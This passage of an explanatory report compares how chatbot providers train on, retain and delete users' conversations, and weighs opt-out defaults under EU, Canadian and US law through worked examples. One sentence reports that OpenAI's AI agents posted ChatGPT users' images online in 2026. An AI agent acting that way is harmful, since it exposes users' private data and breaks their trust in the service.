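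| Google (Gemini) | On for adults | Gemini Apps activity > "Keep activity" | Off by default for managed Workspace accounts | On: 18 months unless changed. Off: 72 hours. Reviewed chats: up to 3 years | A subset of chats, and for safety even when off | Teenagers' chats only if they opt in | Jul–Oct 2026 |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | On, except in six countries | Privacy > "Training on conversation activity" | Off for work accounts | Same for both: 18 months by default | Yes, with no opt-out | Signed-in users under 18 excluded | Aug 2026 |
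| Meta (Meta AI) | On | No general opt-out. Europeans can object | – | No fixed period | Yes | Accounts from age 13, probably included | 2023–Mar 2026 |
| xAI (Grok) | On | On X: Privacy & Safety > "Grok & Third-party Collaborators". Separate controls on grok.com | – | – | Yes | – | Feb 2026 |
| Amazon (Nova) | Apparently on | Not specified | – | Indefinite | Chats "may be reviewed" | Unclear | May 2025 |
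| DeepSeek | Unclear, but chats may be used | Policy offers an opt-out, path unclear | – | – | Yes | – | Feb 2026 |

Neither study covers the chatbot of the French developer Mistral, so its users have to check its settings themselves.

Microsoft excludes more people from training than the other providers do. It does not train on chats from signed-out users or from users in Brazil, mainland China, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea or Vietnam, though it may later extend training to some of those countries. Signed-out ChatGPT users, by contrast, have to turn training off themselves. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, that choice is stored only in the browser where they make it, so they must opt out again on another device.

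Meta offers the least choice. It lists people's interactions with its AI features among the data it uses to develop its models, and PolitiFact reported in November 2025 that people who use the chatbot cannot opt out. The form that a widely shared post had recommended for opting out only lets people report answers that contain someone's personal information. Meta also announced that it would train on Europeans' public posts and conversations with its chatbot, but Fortune (2025) reported that they could opt out.

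Meta excludes private WhatsApp conversations from this training, but it may train on messages that people choose to share with its AI features, according to a clarification it added in March 2026 to *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025). If Marek sends Lena, the physiotherapist in the earlier example, a private message about the lost notes, and she shares it with Meta AI to get help with a reply, his words could become training data, even though he never used the chatbot and has no setting to change.

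Whether a provider trains on a business customer's chats by default depends more on the account than on the content. OpenAI doesn't train on chats from its business products or API by default, and BGR's *How To Stop Google Gemini From Training On Your Personal Chats* describes the same default for Workspace accounts managed by an employer. If Lena pastes the email with Joan's complaint into her clinic's business account, it is excluded from training by default. If she pastes it into a personal ChatGPT account, even a paid one, the consumer default applies.

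Providers may store conversations even when they don't train on them. Some of Anthropic's business customers had arranged for it to keep none of their data. Since June 9, 2026, they have had to accept 30 days' storage to use the company's most capable models, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Anthropic says it stores the data because some attacks become visible only across many requests. By default, its staff can't read the stored chats.

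### What users lose by refusing

ChatGPT users lose very little by opting out of training. Their chats stay in the history, and memory has its own setting. Copilot users can also opt out of training and keep personalization.

Gemini has one setting, "Keep activity", for both saving chats and training on them. If a user turns it off, they can't return to new chats later, and Google disconnects Gemini from Gmail, Drive, Calendar, Maps, Photos, YouTube and several other services. Someone who uses Gemini to search their email therefore has to allow training on their chats or give up the feature. Christakis points out that many people use a chatbot as a workspace, returning to the same thread about a project or an illness, and so may leave the setting on for reasons unrelated to training.

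Users can easily opt back into training without noticing. Google tells them that turning the setting back on restores Gemini's access to the apps they had connected. Someone who turns it on for one task, such as finding a flight confirmation, has to remember to turn it off afterward to opt out again.

### What the setting doesn't cover

Rating a response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can override a user's choice to opt out of training. Suppose Tom has turned off training in ChatGPT and asks it to draft a letter to his landlord. If he gives the first draft a thumbs-down because it is too long, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, including his address and what he wrote about his daughter's asthma. Christakis reports that Grok has a similar exception.

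Google collects even more when a user who has turned off "Keep activity" sends feedback. It takes the last 24 hours of that user's chats, including uploads and data from connected apps. Staff review this material, and Google keeps it for up to three years, disconnected from the account. If Tom complained about a long letter, Google could therefore also collect an unrelated chat from the same morning.

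When a user rates a conversation, Anthropic takes only that conversation and doesn't combine it with the user's other chats. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the rated conversation for up to five years, removes the link to the user's ID before using it, and may train on it.

Anthropic may also train models for its Safeguards team on conversations that its systems flag for safety review, even if the user has opted out of training. It keeps flagged chats for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. A model that only classifies chats as harmful or harmless can't repeat their contents to another customer, but Anthropic doesn't specify what kinds of model it trains on flagged chats.

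OpenAI has a narrower exception for its Trusted Access programs, which support more sensitive work. When someone uses one of these programs, Daybreak, on a personal account, OpenAI may use content from those sessions to improve its models even if the user has turned training off. OpenAI says the purpose is to strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse. The opt-out still applies to the user's other chats.

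Other exceptions depend on how a company defines training. Copilot's opt-out stops Microsoft from training generative models on future chats, but Microsoft may still use those chats for "other general product or system improvements" and for advertising and security. Google's setting does not stop the company from anonymizing chats and using the resulting data to improve its services. Given Zaman and Garimella's experiment, users have reason to ask how Google anonymizes the data.

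A single company may have several training settings. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, has a separate setting for whether OpenAI can train on the wider environment of a task, which could include files the user never pasted into a message. Neither the ChatGPT switch nor the privacy portal changes this setting. ChatGPT's voice mode also has its own control, and Copilot has separate switches for typed and spoken conversations.

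Anthropic excludes the raw content of connected services, such as a user's Google Drive, from its training data, but includes anything copied from them into the chat. If a user lets Claude open a patient's complaint through a connected service, the raw file is excluded, whereas a pasted complaint is part of the conversation. Claude's reply is part of the conversation in both cases, so personal details that it repeats may still become training data.

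Temporary chats let users keep one conversation out of training without changing the main setting. OpenAI doesn't train on them or show them in the history, but may keep them for up to 30 days for safety. If the user saves one, it becomes an ordinary chat, and the main setting applies. Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours, during which human reviewers may read them for safety. Anthropic calls them incognito chats and doesn't use them to improve Claude, even if the user allows training on other chats. Anthropic doesn't explain whether this still applies when a chat is flagged for safety.

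A temporary chat in ChatGPT can still draw on ChatGPT's existing memories of the user. The user must choose between this personalized version and one without memories before the conversation begins.

### Anthropic's change in 2025

Until 2025, Anthropic's default was stricter than its competitors'. Its old privacy policy, as King and colleagues quote it, allowed training on a chat only if the user had "explicitly opted in". An older Anthropic page, *Data input controls and audit*, treated sending feedback as another form of permission. According to *Anthropic users face a new choice*, a news report on the change, the company also told users it would automatically delete their prompts and the replies from its back-end systems within 30 days. It made exceptions for legal requirements and flagged chats.

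Anthropic announced new consumer terms on August 28, 2025, in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*. The terms covered the Free, Pro and Max plans, including Claude Code sessions on those accounts. They did not cover Claude for Work, the government and education services, or the developer API.

New users would see the training choice when they signed up. Existing users got a pop-up that asked them to accept the new terms and decide about training. They could put off the decision at first, but after the deadline they had to choose in order to keep using Claude. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* records that the company moved the effective date from September 28 to October 8.

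Anthropic described the update as "giving users the choice", but Christakis reports that the "Help Improve Claude" toggle was on by default and was part of the process of accepting the new terms. Anyone who accepted them without changing the toggle therefore allowed training. This makes the arrangement an opt-out, although Anthropic's help pages still describe training as something users "choose to allow". The wording has confused even specialists. King and colleagues correctly describe a move to an opt-out in their main text but describe the reverse in a footnote. The next section discusses whether leaving a preset toggle alone counts as permission.

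The new terms applied only to new chats and to old chats that the user resumed. For example, if a user had discussed a diagnosis with Claude in 2024 and returned to that conversation in November 2025 with the toggle on, it came under the new terms.

Anthropic extended data retention from 30 days to five years for users who allowed training. The 30-day period still applied to users who refused. Anthropic said the longer period would support model development and safety improvements, and it now says it may keep the data in de-identified form in its training systems for that time. Christakis objects to tying retention to training consent because a person who agrees to help improve the model also accepts much longer storage, though deleting a conversation overrides the longer period.

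The change from "30 days to five years" needs two qualifications. According to Anthropic's current help page, the 30 days start when the user deletes a chat, so a chat that someone keeps in their history for two years may be stored for longer than that even with training off. The retention period for feedback, meaning data that users submitted with a rating or bug report, fell from ten years on the older page to five in the 2025 terms.

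When the reporters asked what had prompted the change, Anthropic referred them to its announcement. In it, the company said users' data would help future models improve at coding, analysis and reasoning, and would make systems that detect harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations.

### Two comparisons of provider policies

King and colleagues studied what a US consumer could learn about training from the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and by some estimates they account for nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. The researchers started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links, then opened an account with each chatbot to find documents that the policy didn't link to. They collected 28 documents in total.

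They read and labelled these by hand, using categories based mainly on California's consumer privacy law, and a second team member checked each person's work. They avoided language models for this because the output might include invented findings.

King and colleagues conclude that all six developers they studied appear to train on consumers' chats by default, and that four also appear to include children's chats. They found important details scattered across secondary policies and help pages. OpenAI's practices alone span at least six documents. They describe a two-tier system in which business customers get privacy by default, while consumers have to ask for it or can't get it.

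The conclusion about defaults is well supported for five companies and weaker for Amazon. Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in the Nova chatbot that interactions may help to "improve our services, including AI models". Their summary table marks Amazon's default as "Not Specified". The study's text and table are also inconsistent on two smaller points. Amazon accepts users from age 13 according to the text, but not according to the table. In the text, the researchers found no clear way to opt out at Google, but the table lists one, and Google's current pages explain how to opt out.

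Some findings are already out of date. In May 2025, Microsoft did not train on the contents of uploaded files. By August 2026, it trained on uploaded images and files after taking steps to remove identifying information. King and colleagues found that only Microsoft described removing specific kinds of personal data from chats before training, but OpenAI and Anthropic now describe masking or filtering such data too. A privacy officer who relies on a published comparison should therefore check the date of each entry.

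Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, compares the policies of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek along with their warnings, toggles and settings screens, all collected between February 1 and 23, 2026. The study leaves out Copilot and Meta AI because they are built into larger products with their own data flows. It also leaves out business accounts and minors, and doesn't examine voice modes systematically.

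This approach shows details that someone reading only the policy can miss, such as which features a user loses by refusing and what a thumbs-down does. Christakis found that all five providers reserve the right to have people read conversations, but only Gemini warns users about it in the interface. OpenAI similarly advises users not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want reviewed, but on a help page they are unlikely to have open while chatting.

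Like the Stanford study, Christakis's summary slightly overstates the evidence. Christakis concludes that every major provider trains by default, but the study's entry for DeepSeek describes the default as unclear. Christakis also found that X, the social network that offers Grok, revised its terms in January 2026 so that the "content" users license to it includes their prompts and Grok's replies. Users who have turned off training might not expect such a broad license.

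Two of Christakis's ten recommendations would change the settings described here most directly. One is that providers should separate chat history, retention and training, so that refusing one doesn't affect the others. The other is that a feedback click should not override an opt-out. A third recommendation is a "Sealed Mode" for health and other sensitive topics, with no training or advertising, strict retention limits, little human access, and encryption to enforce the limits. Christakis presents this mode as feasible at scale but leaves the technical design open.

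Both studies examine what companies tell the public, so neither can confirm that a company follows its policy or show how many users find and change the setting.

### Why providers want users' chats

The providers give broadly similar reasons for training on users' conversations. OpenAI says it makes its models more accurate, safer, and better at solving users' specific problems. Google is more specific, saying it uses chats to learn which model is best suited to a question, to train new models for such requests, and to reduce accidental activations of its voice assistant.

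Microsoft expects training on more diverse conversations to help its models with regional languages, geography, cultural references and current topics. Meta likewise argues that AI for Europeans should be trained on European data. These benefits are plausible because prompts from paid writers can differ from users' prompts.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft don't quantify the benefit in these explanations, so users can't tell how much worse the product would be if more people refused. The reasons also don't all require the same use of the data. A company could learn which model suits a question from the kind of private count described in the previous section, but to learn how people write in a regional language, it might want to train the model to predict their messages, which is riskier.

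Advertising is a separate use of conversations that users may confuse with training. Instagram's terms allow Meta to use people's interactions with its AI both to develop its AI and to personalize ads, according to Open Terms Archive's *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*. Microsoft may use Copilot history to personalize ads if the user's ad and personalization settings allow it, and the training setting doesn't affect this. Google says it doesn't currently use Gemini chats to show ads.

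### Do providers disclose whether user turns count toward the loss?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft do not tell users in these policies and help pages whether they train their models to predict users' messages or mask those messages so that the models learn to predict only the replies.

The closest statements describe which data the companies use. OpenAI may use "the user's prompts, the model's responses", images and files, and Anthropic's training data includes the "entire related conversation". Both descriptions are compatible with computing the loss on the full sequence or only on the model's responses. Google uses its reviewers' suggested replies, which points to training on replies in that one process. But this doesn't show how much weight the preceding user turns get, or how Google trains on unreviewed chats.

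Companies reassure users about memorization. Microsoft tells Copilot users that it trains its models to learn general relationships in language, "not to memorize specific conversations", and that it tests and filters them to keep them from reproducing training data. Microsoft is describing its intentions here, and it gives no test results and doesn't mention how much weight training gives to users' messages.

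Neither of the two comparisons shows whether a provider includes user turns in the training loss or masks them. King and colleagues' table of training data puts "user chat inputs/outputs" in a single row, so a company that masks user turns and one that doesn't would both get a "Yes". Christakis separates four uses that providers group under "improvement": training future models, later-stage training such as reinforcement learning, building safety classifiers, and product analytics. Each of the first two could include user turns in the loss or exclude them.

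A provider could disclose how it uses chats in a sentence or two, without publishing its data or code. The statement would need to cover every stage at which the company uses chats, and any user simulators. Business customers can ask for such a statement when negotiating a contract, but consumers have to decide whether to leave the setting on without this information.

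## Whether an opt-out counts as valid permission

A user who leaves on a training setting that was on by default has not consented under EU law. Training on the user's chats may still be lawful, because consent is only one of the possible legal grounds. Whether it is fair to users is a separate ethical question that depends largely on what they would choose if they had to decide. Under both opt-out and opt-in systems, other people mentioned in the chats are not asked for permission.

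### Consent and legitimate interests

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a company to have a legal ground for each use of personal data. Consent is one such ground, and it must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and expressed through a statement or a clear action. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count. The EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to a pre-ticked cookie box in its 2019 *Planet49* judgment, and a training toggle that is on by default works much like such a box. Clicking "Accept" on new terms is an action, but it doesn't clearly express a choice about a toggle on the same screen.

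A company can instead rely on its "legitimate interests", as Google does for EU users' chats. This legal basis doesn't require anyone's agreement, but the company must pass a three-step test. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, explained how the test applies to AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

Suppose a user named Nadia writes, "My friend Owen has Crohn's disease. He teaches at the primary school in our village and hasn't told the head. How can I help?" The model suggests offering lifts to the hospital and asking what Owen can eat when his Crohn's flares up. Training on users' chats is on by default, and Nadia hasn't changed the setting.

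1. The company's interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The EDPB gives developing a chatbot to assist users as an example, so the company can probably pass this step. A vague purpose such as "improving our services" would be harder to defend.
2. The use of the data must be necessary, which means that no less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose. A model can learn to give advice about a sick friend without Owen's name, job or village, so the company would have to explain why it kept them.
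3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest. Regulators consider what those people could reasonably expect, including whether the data was public, whether they have a relationship with the company, and what it told them.

The third step is easier for the company to pass with Nadia than with Owen. Nadia has an account and may have seen a notice about training. Owen has no account, his illness isn't public, and he doesn't know that the chat exists. If people's interests outweigh the company's, the company can add measures that reduce the effect on them, but the EDPB warns against confusing these with measures that the GDPR already requires.

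People can also object to a use based on legitimate interests, for reasons related to their own situation. The company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Nadia's training toggle goes further, because she can opt out without giving a reason. Owen has the same legal right to object but no practical way to use it. Even for someone who does object, ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls the right "largely theoretical" once a model has learned from the data, because nobody can easily remove one person's contribution.

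The GDPR normally requires a company to inform people when it obtains their data from someone else, unless this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) accept this exception for some scraping. A chatbot company would probably claim it too, since it would have to work out who Owen is before it could contact him.

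### The stricter rule for health data

The GDPR prohibits the use of health data, and of data about matters such as religion and sexuality, unless a specific exception applies. Legitimate interests are not an exception. The two most relevant exceptions here are for explicit consent and for information that the person has clearly made public, and neither covers Owen. If Nadia had written about her own illness, she could have given explicit consent, but leaving a toggle on would not have been enough.

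In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court of Justice ruled that if a company collects a set of data together and can't separate the sensitive items at that point, even one such item brings the whole set under the prohibition on processing sensitive data. Taken literally, this would cover almost any large chat log.

The Higher Regional Court of Cologne was more lenient in May 2025, when it refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public posts. For sensitive data about third parties that Meta had not sought out, the court held that the prohibition applies only once the affected person asks for removal. This was an urgent ruling about public posts, so it offers limited support for training on private chats. Owen is also in a worse position than someone named in a public post, because he can't find the text and ask the company to remove it.

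### When the model itself counts as personal data

The GDPR may still apply after training, because a model that has memorized personal data can itself contain it. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set, or that ordinary queries could produce such data, even by accident. Regulators must consider every method the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and judge each model separately.

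The opinion sets no percentage for "insignificant". Furukawa and Oprea recovered up to 1.7% of training questions almost word for word, even with user turns masked. Some of those matches were probably coincidence. A company with millions of chats would need to show that its own rate for personal data was far lower before it could call its model anonymous.

The answer also affects what happens if the training was unlawful. The EDPB describes three situations:

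| Situation | Effect on later use of the model |
|---|---|
| The model retains personal data, and the same company uses it | Regulators decide case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful |
| The model retains personal data, and another company uses it | The second company should have checked whether the developer trained it lawfully |
| The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone deploys it | The original breach should not affect later use |

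A business that builds on a supplier's model therefore has reason to ask which chats the supplier used and on what legal ground. The third situation also gives developers a reason to reduce memorization, because succeeding could protect the model even if they had no right to use the chats.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

EU lawmakers may soon make it easier to train on chats without consent. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. One change would amend the GDPR to state that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI.

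The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, at first rejected this provision. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* describes an April 2026 draft that omitted it, and Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that the May 21 draft also omitted it. The Council then restored the provision as Article 88bis in the position it announced on October 21 in *Digital rulebook* (2026), so reports from the spring are out of date on this point.

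KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German analysis of the text, finds that the balancing test would remain because it is part of the legitimate-interests ground. The right to object would apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal ground. Training data could contain sensitive data only incidentally, and a company that found any would have to delete it. If deletion were technically impossible, the company would have to keep the data out of the model's output and away from third parties.

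It is unclear how the exception for incidentally collected data would apply to chats. A company doesn't set out to collect a user's diagnosis, but it knows that people regularly ask chatbots about health. Regulators would have to decide whether health data is still "incidental" when a company can predict that a large share of its training conversations will contain it.

The European privacy group noyb reads the text very differently. According to its statement *AI* (2026), companies could automatically assume that their interest outweighs people's rights. The group adds that the permission would cover people who were never customers, and data entered decades ago, including in chats. KIberblick's reading fits the text better, because the text refers to the existing legal ground, which includes the balancing test. But noyb has reason to worry about the practical effect, because a company could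 cite the new article as evidence that lawmakers had already accepted its interest in training.

The Council also wants to clarify that pseudonymized data, in which codes or similar substitutes replace direct identifiers, would not be personal data for a recipient who can't identify the people in it. This would be little help to a chatbot company that separates chats from accounts but can still link them. Even without her account details, Nadia's message would identify Owen to many people in the village.

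None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to agree on its position in February 2027 and then negotiate with the Council. Parliament's political groups were still far apart in early October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). Rudl also reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Germany's reported objections concern matters such as cookies and trade secrets, so its vote isn't evidence that it opposes the AI provision.

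### What regulators and courts have decided

Italy's case against OpenAI came closest to settling whether a company may train on users' data, but it ended without an answer. In March 2023, the Italian data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing Italians' data. Within weeks, OpenAI introduced an opt-out from training, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The authority later fined the company €15 million. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reports that the authority found OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on users' personal data "without having an adequate legal basis".

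A court in Rome annulled OpenAI's €15 million fine on March 18, 2026. The court's full reasoning, published in May, shows that it did so on jurisdictional grounds (PPC Land, *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close*, 2026). Under the GDPR, one national regulator takes the lead on a company's cross-border activities. Ireland's regulator had taken that role for OpenAI in February 2024, nine months before the Italian authority issued its fine. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had a legal ground for training.

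Ireland's Data Protection Commission now matters more than any other regulator, because many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. It does much of its AI work before products launch, through voluntary discussions with companies (Data Protection Commission, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, 2026). In June 2024, such discussions led Meta to pause its plan to train on Europeans' public posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with improved notices and an improved process for objecting. In August 2024, the commission went to court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently.

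These interventions changed companies' practices, but they concerned public posts and set no precedent for chats. Italy has since fined another chatbot company, Character Technologies, €158,000. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, a July 2026 news report, lists an inadequate privacy notice and weak protection for minors among the violations, but does not mention a finding on the legal ground for training.

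In May 2026, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), which examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI found non-compliant in Canadian ChatGPT privacy probe*, the regulators accepted OpenAI's overall purposes but found that its original training broke Canadian privacy laws, including in its use of people's conversations with ChatGPT. MLT Aikins' *Canadian privacy regulators release landmark joint investigation findings on OpenAI's ChatGPT* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists failures in consent, transparency, retention and access to data.

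Under the Canadian findings, a company must obtain valid consent where the law requires it, even if its purpose is useful. The findings concern early models and OpenAI's practices at the time, so they don't establish that its current opt-out breaks Canadian law. South Korea's regulator took a similar approach to consent in the Iruda case. It decided in 2021 that users had not explicitly consented to the training of a chatbot by accepting log-in terms that mentioned "new service development".

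### The position in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so a company doesn't usually need a legal ground before it trains on a chat. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act if the company's conduct is unfair or deceptive, for instance if it breaks its own privacy promises. In February 2024, FTC staff warned companies against starting to train AI on customers' data while announcing this only through a quiet, retroactive change to their terms (*AI (and other) Companies: Quietly Changing Your Terms of Service Could Be Unfair or Deceptive*).

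The FTC's warning concerns changes to existing promises and doesn't require opt-in consent for every new chat. When Anthropic changed its policy in 2025, it showed users a pop-up and left old chats out unless the user resumed them, so the change was neither quiet nor fully retroactive. A company that had promised not to train on chats, then edited its policy and used the whole archive, would be at much greater risk of FTC action. The FTC has ordered three companies to delete models or algorithms built with improperly used personal data, but King and colleagues, writing in 2025, note that it had not taken such action against a large language model developer.

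California's privacy law gives residents the right to opt out of the sale or sharing of their data, and to limit some uses of sensitive data. According to King and colleagues, the law doesn't prohibit collection, and none of the six rights they list is a general right to stop the company that collected the data from training on it. A separate California law on training data took effect in 2026, but it requires only high-level summaries from developers.

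Some other states require consent for sensitive data. Virginia's law, for example, covers health diagnoses, but it exempts internal research to develop or improve products. A chatbot company could argue that training falls under this exemption. Washington's My Health My Data Act is stricter. It requires consent to collect health data beyond what a requested service needs, and people can sue under it. It also protects people who aren't the company's customers, so it might help Owen if he lived in Washington.

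Private lawsuits have challenged related practices. In January 2025, a LinkedIn customer accused the company of using private messages to train AI, but withdrew the case within days, after LinkedIn showed that it had not done so. In August 2025, a California man sued Otter.ai, which makes software that transcribes meetings. He had no Otter account, and alleged that the company had recorded him in someone else's meeting and used such recordings for training without his consent. His complaint resembles Owen's situation, except that he was present and had a chance to notice the recording.

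### The arguments for opt-out and opt-in

Supporters of an opt-out can argue that training on chats benefits every user while placing only a small burden on each. Developers can use real chats to find where a model fails, including on safety. If only volunteers contribute, the data could leave out people who write in less common languages or rarely explore settings, and the model may serve them less well. People who object can still refuse, and in ChatGPT they lose very little if they do.

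The low leakage in some of the earlier tests gives this argument some support, although only the companies can check whether their models reproduce private chats. Low leakage would also address only one objection, since a person may not want a company to reuse a conversation about a divorce even if nobody else will ever see it.

Representative data is valuable, but a company may not need an opt-out to get it. WildChat and the donated histories show that researchers can collect chats with explicit consent. Volunteers differ from other users, but a company could recruit more people from the missing groups. This would cost more than an opt-out, which provides the data for free. Companies that want to justify the opt-out could publish how much worse their models become without the data it provides.

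Supporters of opt-in doubt that people who leave the training setting on have made a choice. King and colleagues summarize research showing that privacy policies often require a graduate education to understand, and that reading all the ones a person encounters would take hundreds of hours. Christakis cites a study in which 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks of chatbots. Users who don't know that training happens can't refuse it, even if the setting is easy to find.

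The product also encourages people to disclose more than they might elsewhere, because it answers patiently at any hour and doesn't appear to judge them. Christakis argues that warning users not to enter sensitive information, while the design keeps inviting it, risks shifting responsibility onto them. This argument is strongest for conversations about health and relationships. A preset toggle does much less harm when someone asks for help with a spreadsheet formula.

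### How defaults change participation

Experiments in other areas show that defaults can change what people appear to want. In *To Opt-In or Opt-Out? It Depends on the Question* (2001), Bellman, Johnson and Lohse asked people online whether they wanted to hear about further health surveys. About 48% agreed when they had to tick a box to accept, compared with 96% when they had to tick one to refuse. The wording also differed between the two versions, so the default may not explain the whole gap.

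In *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked 161 people to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be organ donors. Only 42% became donors when the default was not to donate, compared with 82% when the default was to donate unless they opted out. When people had to choose with no default, 79% chose to donate, so the opt-out default came much closer to what people wanted.

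This result supports the opt-out for organ donation. It can't be carried over to chat training, because people may feel very differently about helping a patient and helping a company improve a product. Similar evidence about chat training would help settle the dispute. A provider could show some users a screen with two equally prominent buttons, neither preselected, and compare the share who agree with the share of other users who leave the preset toggle on.

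Suppose 40 of 100 users would allow training if they had to choose, but 95 leave it on when it is the default. At least 55 are then contributing chats they would have withheld. Now suppose only 10 switch training on when it is off by default. At least 30 who would have agreed are then left out. The first error is more serious because the 55 users' chats may already have been used to train a model by the time they discover the setting, whereas the 30 can join later and still benefit from the improved model in the meantime.

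A company can avoid relying on a default by asking every user to choose. Anthropic came close in 2025, when it required existing users to decide but showed them a toggle that was already on. A fair version would have no preset answer, explain in a sentence what the company does with the chats, and leave other features unchanged for people who refuse. Some people would still click without reading, but users' answers would be much better evidence of permission than an untouched setting.

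### People who were never asked

Even an ideal choice screen can get permission only from the account holder. Nadia can agree to the use of her own words but can't waive Owen's rights. The GDPR generally doesn't apply to her, since she is writing for personal reasons, but it applies to the company that keeps the chat and trains on it.

One could defend Nadia's decision to ask a chatbot for advice because her question was kind and reasonable, and people discuss their friends' problems all the time without permission. But those reasons don't justify the company reusing the conversation for its own purpose. If Nadia had asked a nurse for the same advice, Owen might not have minded, but he would have had good reason to object if the nurse had saved her words for a training manual.

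Opt-in would help Owen indirectly, because fewer users would contribute chats and the data would include fewer third parties, but it wouldn't give the company his permission. Requiring Nadia to confirm that everyone she mentions has agreed would be worse, since most people would confirm without checking and the company could then blame them.

Owen's protection therefore depends mainly on what the company does with the text. The company could leave out conversations about another identifiable person's health, or rewrite Nadia's message as a general question about supporting a friend with Crohn's disease. Filters will miss some cases, as the earlier tests show. A company that can't reliably protect people like Owen has a reason to use fewer chats, even if its users consent.

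### Whether response-only loss changes the answer

The GDPR still applies when a company computes the training loss only on the model's responses. The Data Protection Commission defines processing as doing something with personal data, such as collecting, storing or using it. The company still stores Nadia's message and runs the model over it, so it needs a legal ground whether or not the loss includes her words. Excluding her words from the loss also doesn't make an opt-out count as consent.

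Masking could still affect whether the company passes the test for legitimate interests. At the necessity step, a regulator could ask why the company needs to train a model to predict users' messages when it could train it to predict only the replies. Training on users' messages is hard to justify for an ordinary assistant because the evidence on model quality is mixed, though a company building a user simulator would have a better reason.

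At the balancing step, masking lowers the risk that the model will reveal what users wrote, but the company may not get much credit for it. If masking costs little and works about as well, a regulator could treat it as part of the GDPR's basic duty to limit the use of personal data, which would make it a requirement rather than an extra measure that counts in the company's favor.

Masking mainly affects whether the model counts as anonymous. Lower leakage makes that claim easier to defend, but the company would also have to test the replies, later training stages and deliberate attacks. The prohibition on using health data applies separately when the company uses Owen's diagnosis for training, even if the finished model never reveals it.

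How much masking matters morally depends on what a person objects to. If Nadia doesn't want the company to profit from a private conversation, masking changes almost nothing. Owen may care more about whether his school finds out, and masking could help him with that. But the reply in Nadia's chat also contains his name and his illness, so his protection depends on how carefully the company masks both sides of the chat.

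## What happens after a user opts out or deletes a chat

Opting out stops a company from training on a user's later chats, and deleting a chat removes it from the user's account. Neither step reliably removes copies already prepared for training, and neither changes a model already trained on the chat. Those copies can also leak directly, as they did in 2026 when OpenAI's AI agents posted ChatGPT users' images online.

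### One deleted chat and its copies

Suppose Nadia regrets telling a chatbot about Owen's Crohn's disease. Three months later, she turns off the training setting and deletes the chat. She needs to do both, because turning off the setting generally doesn't delete old chats, and deleting one chat doesn't keep later ones out of training. By then the company may have copied her message to several places. The table gives examples from providers' policies.

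| Where the chat may remain | What providers promise | What Nadia can check |
|---|---|---|
| Live storage | OpenAI and Anthropic delete it within 30 days, with exceptions for safety and legal duties | Only that it has gone from her history |
| Backups | Google's general policy allows up to six months for encrypted backups | Nothing |
| Reviewers' copies | Google keeps them for up to three years, disconnected from the account | Nothing |
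| Training sets already built | Anthropic leaves the chat out of future training runs. OpenAI's deletion promise excludes chats it has already de-identified and separated from the account | Nothing |
| Models already trained | Anthropic says that earlier data stays in finished models and in training runs already under way | Whether the model reveals a detail when asked, but not whether it has forgotten it |
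| Derived data | ChatGPT's saved memories need separate deletion | Her saved memories, but not statistics, ratings or synthetic chats |

OpenAI's exception for de-identified chats matters because the company separates chats from accounts before training on them. After that, it can't use Nadia's account to find the training copy, even though the text may still identify Owen to people in his village. The separation protects Nadia from anyone who sees the training set but makes her deletion request harder to carry out.

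OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* lets the company aggregate or de-identify personal data and use the result for other purposes, such as analyzing how people use its services. The result could range from a harmless count of users to a synthetic chat that copies parts of Nadia's message.

Users can't inspect any of this, but an auditor with access to the company's systems could. The auditor could open test accounts, write chats with invented names and codes, and delete some chats before the company builds its training set and others afterward. The auditor could then search the storage, backups and training sets for those codes to see which copies the company had removed. A search for exact codes would miss summaries and paraphrases, so the auditor would also need a list of every process that reads the chats.

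### The court order to keep deleted chats

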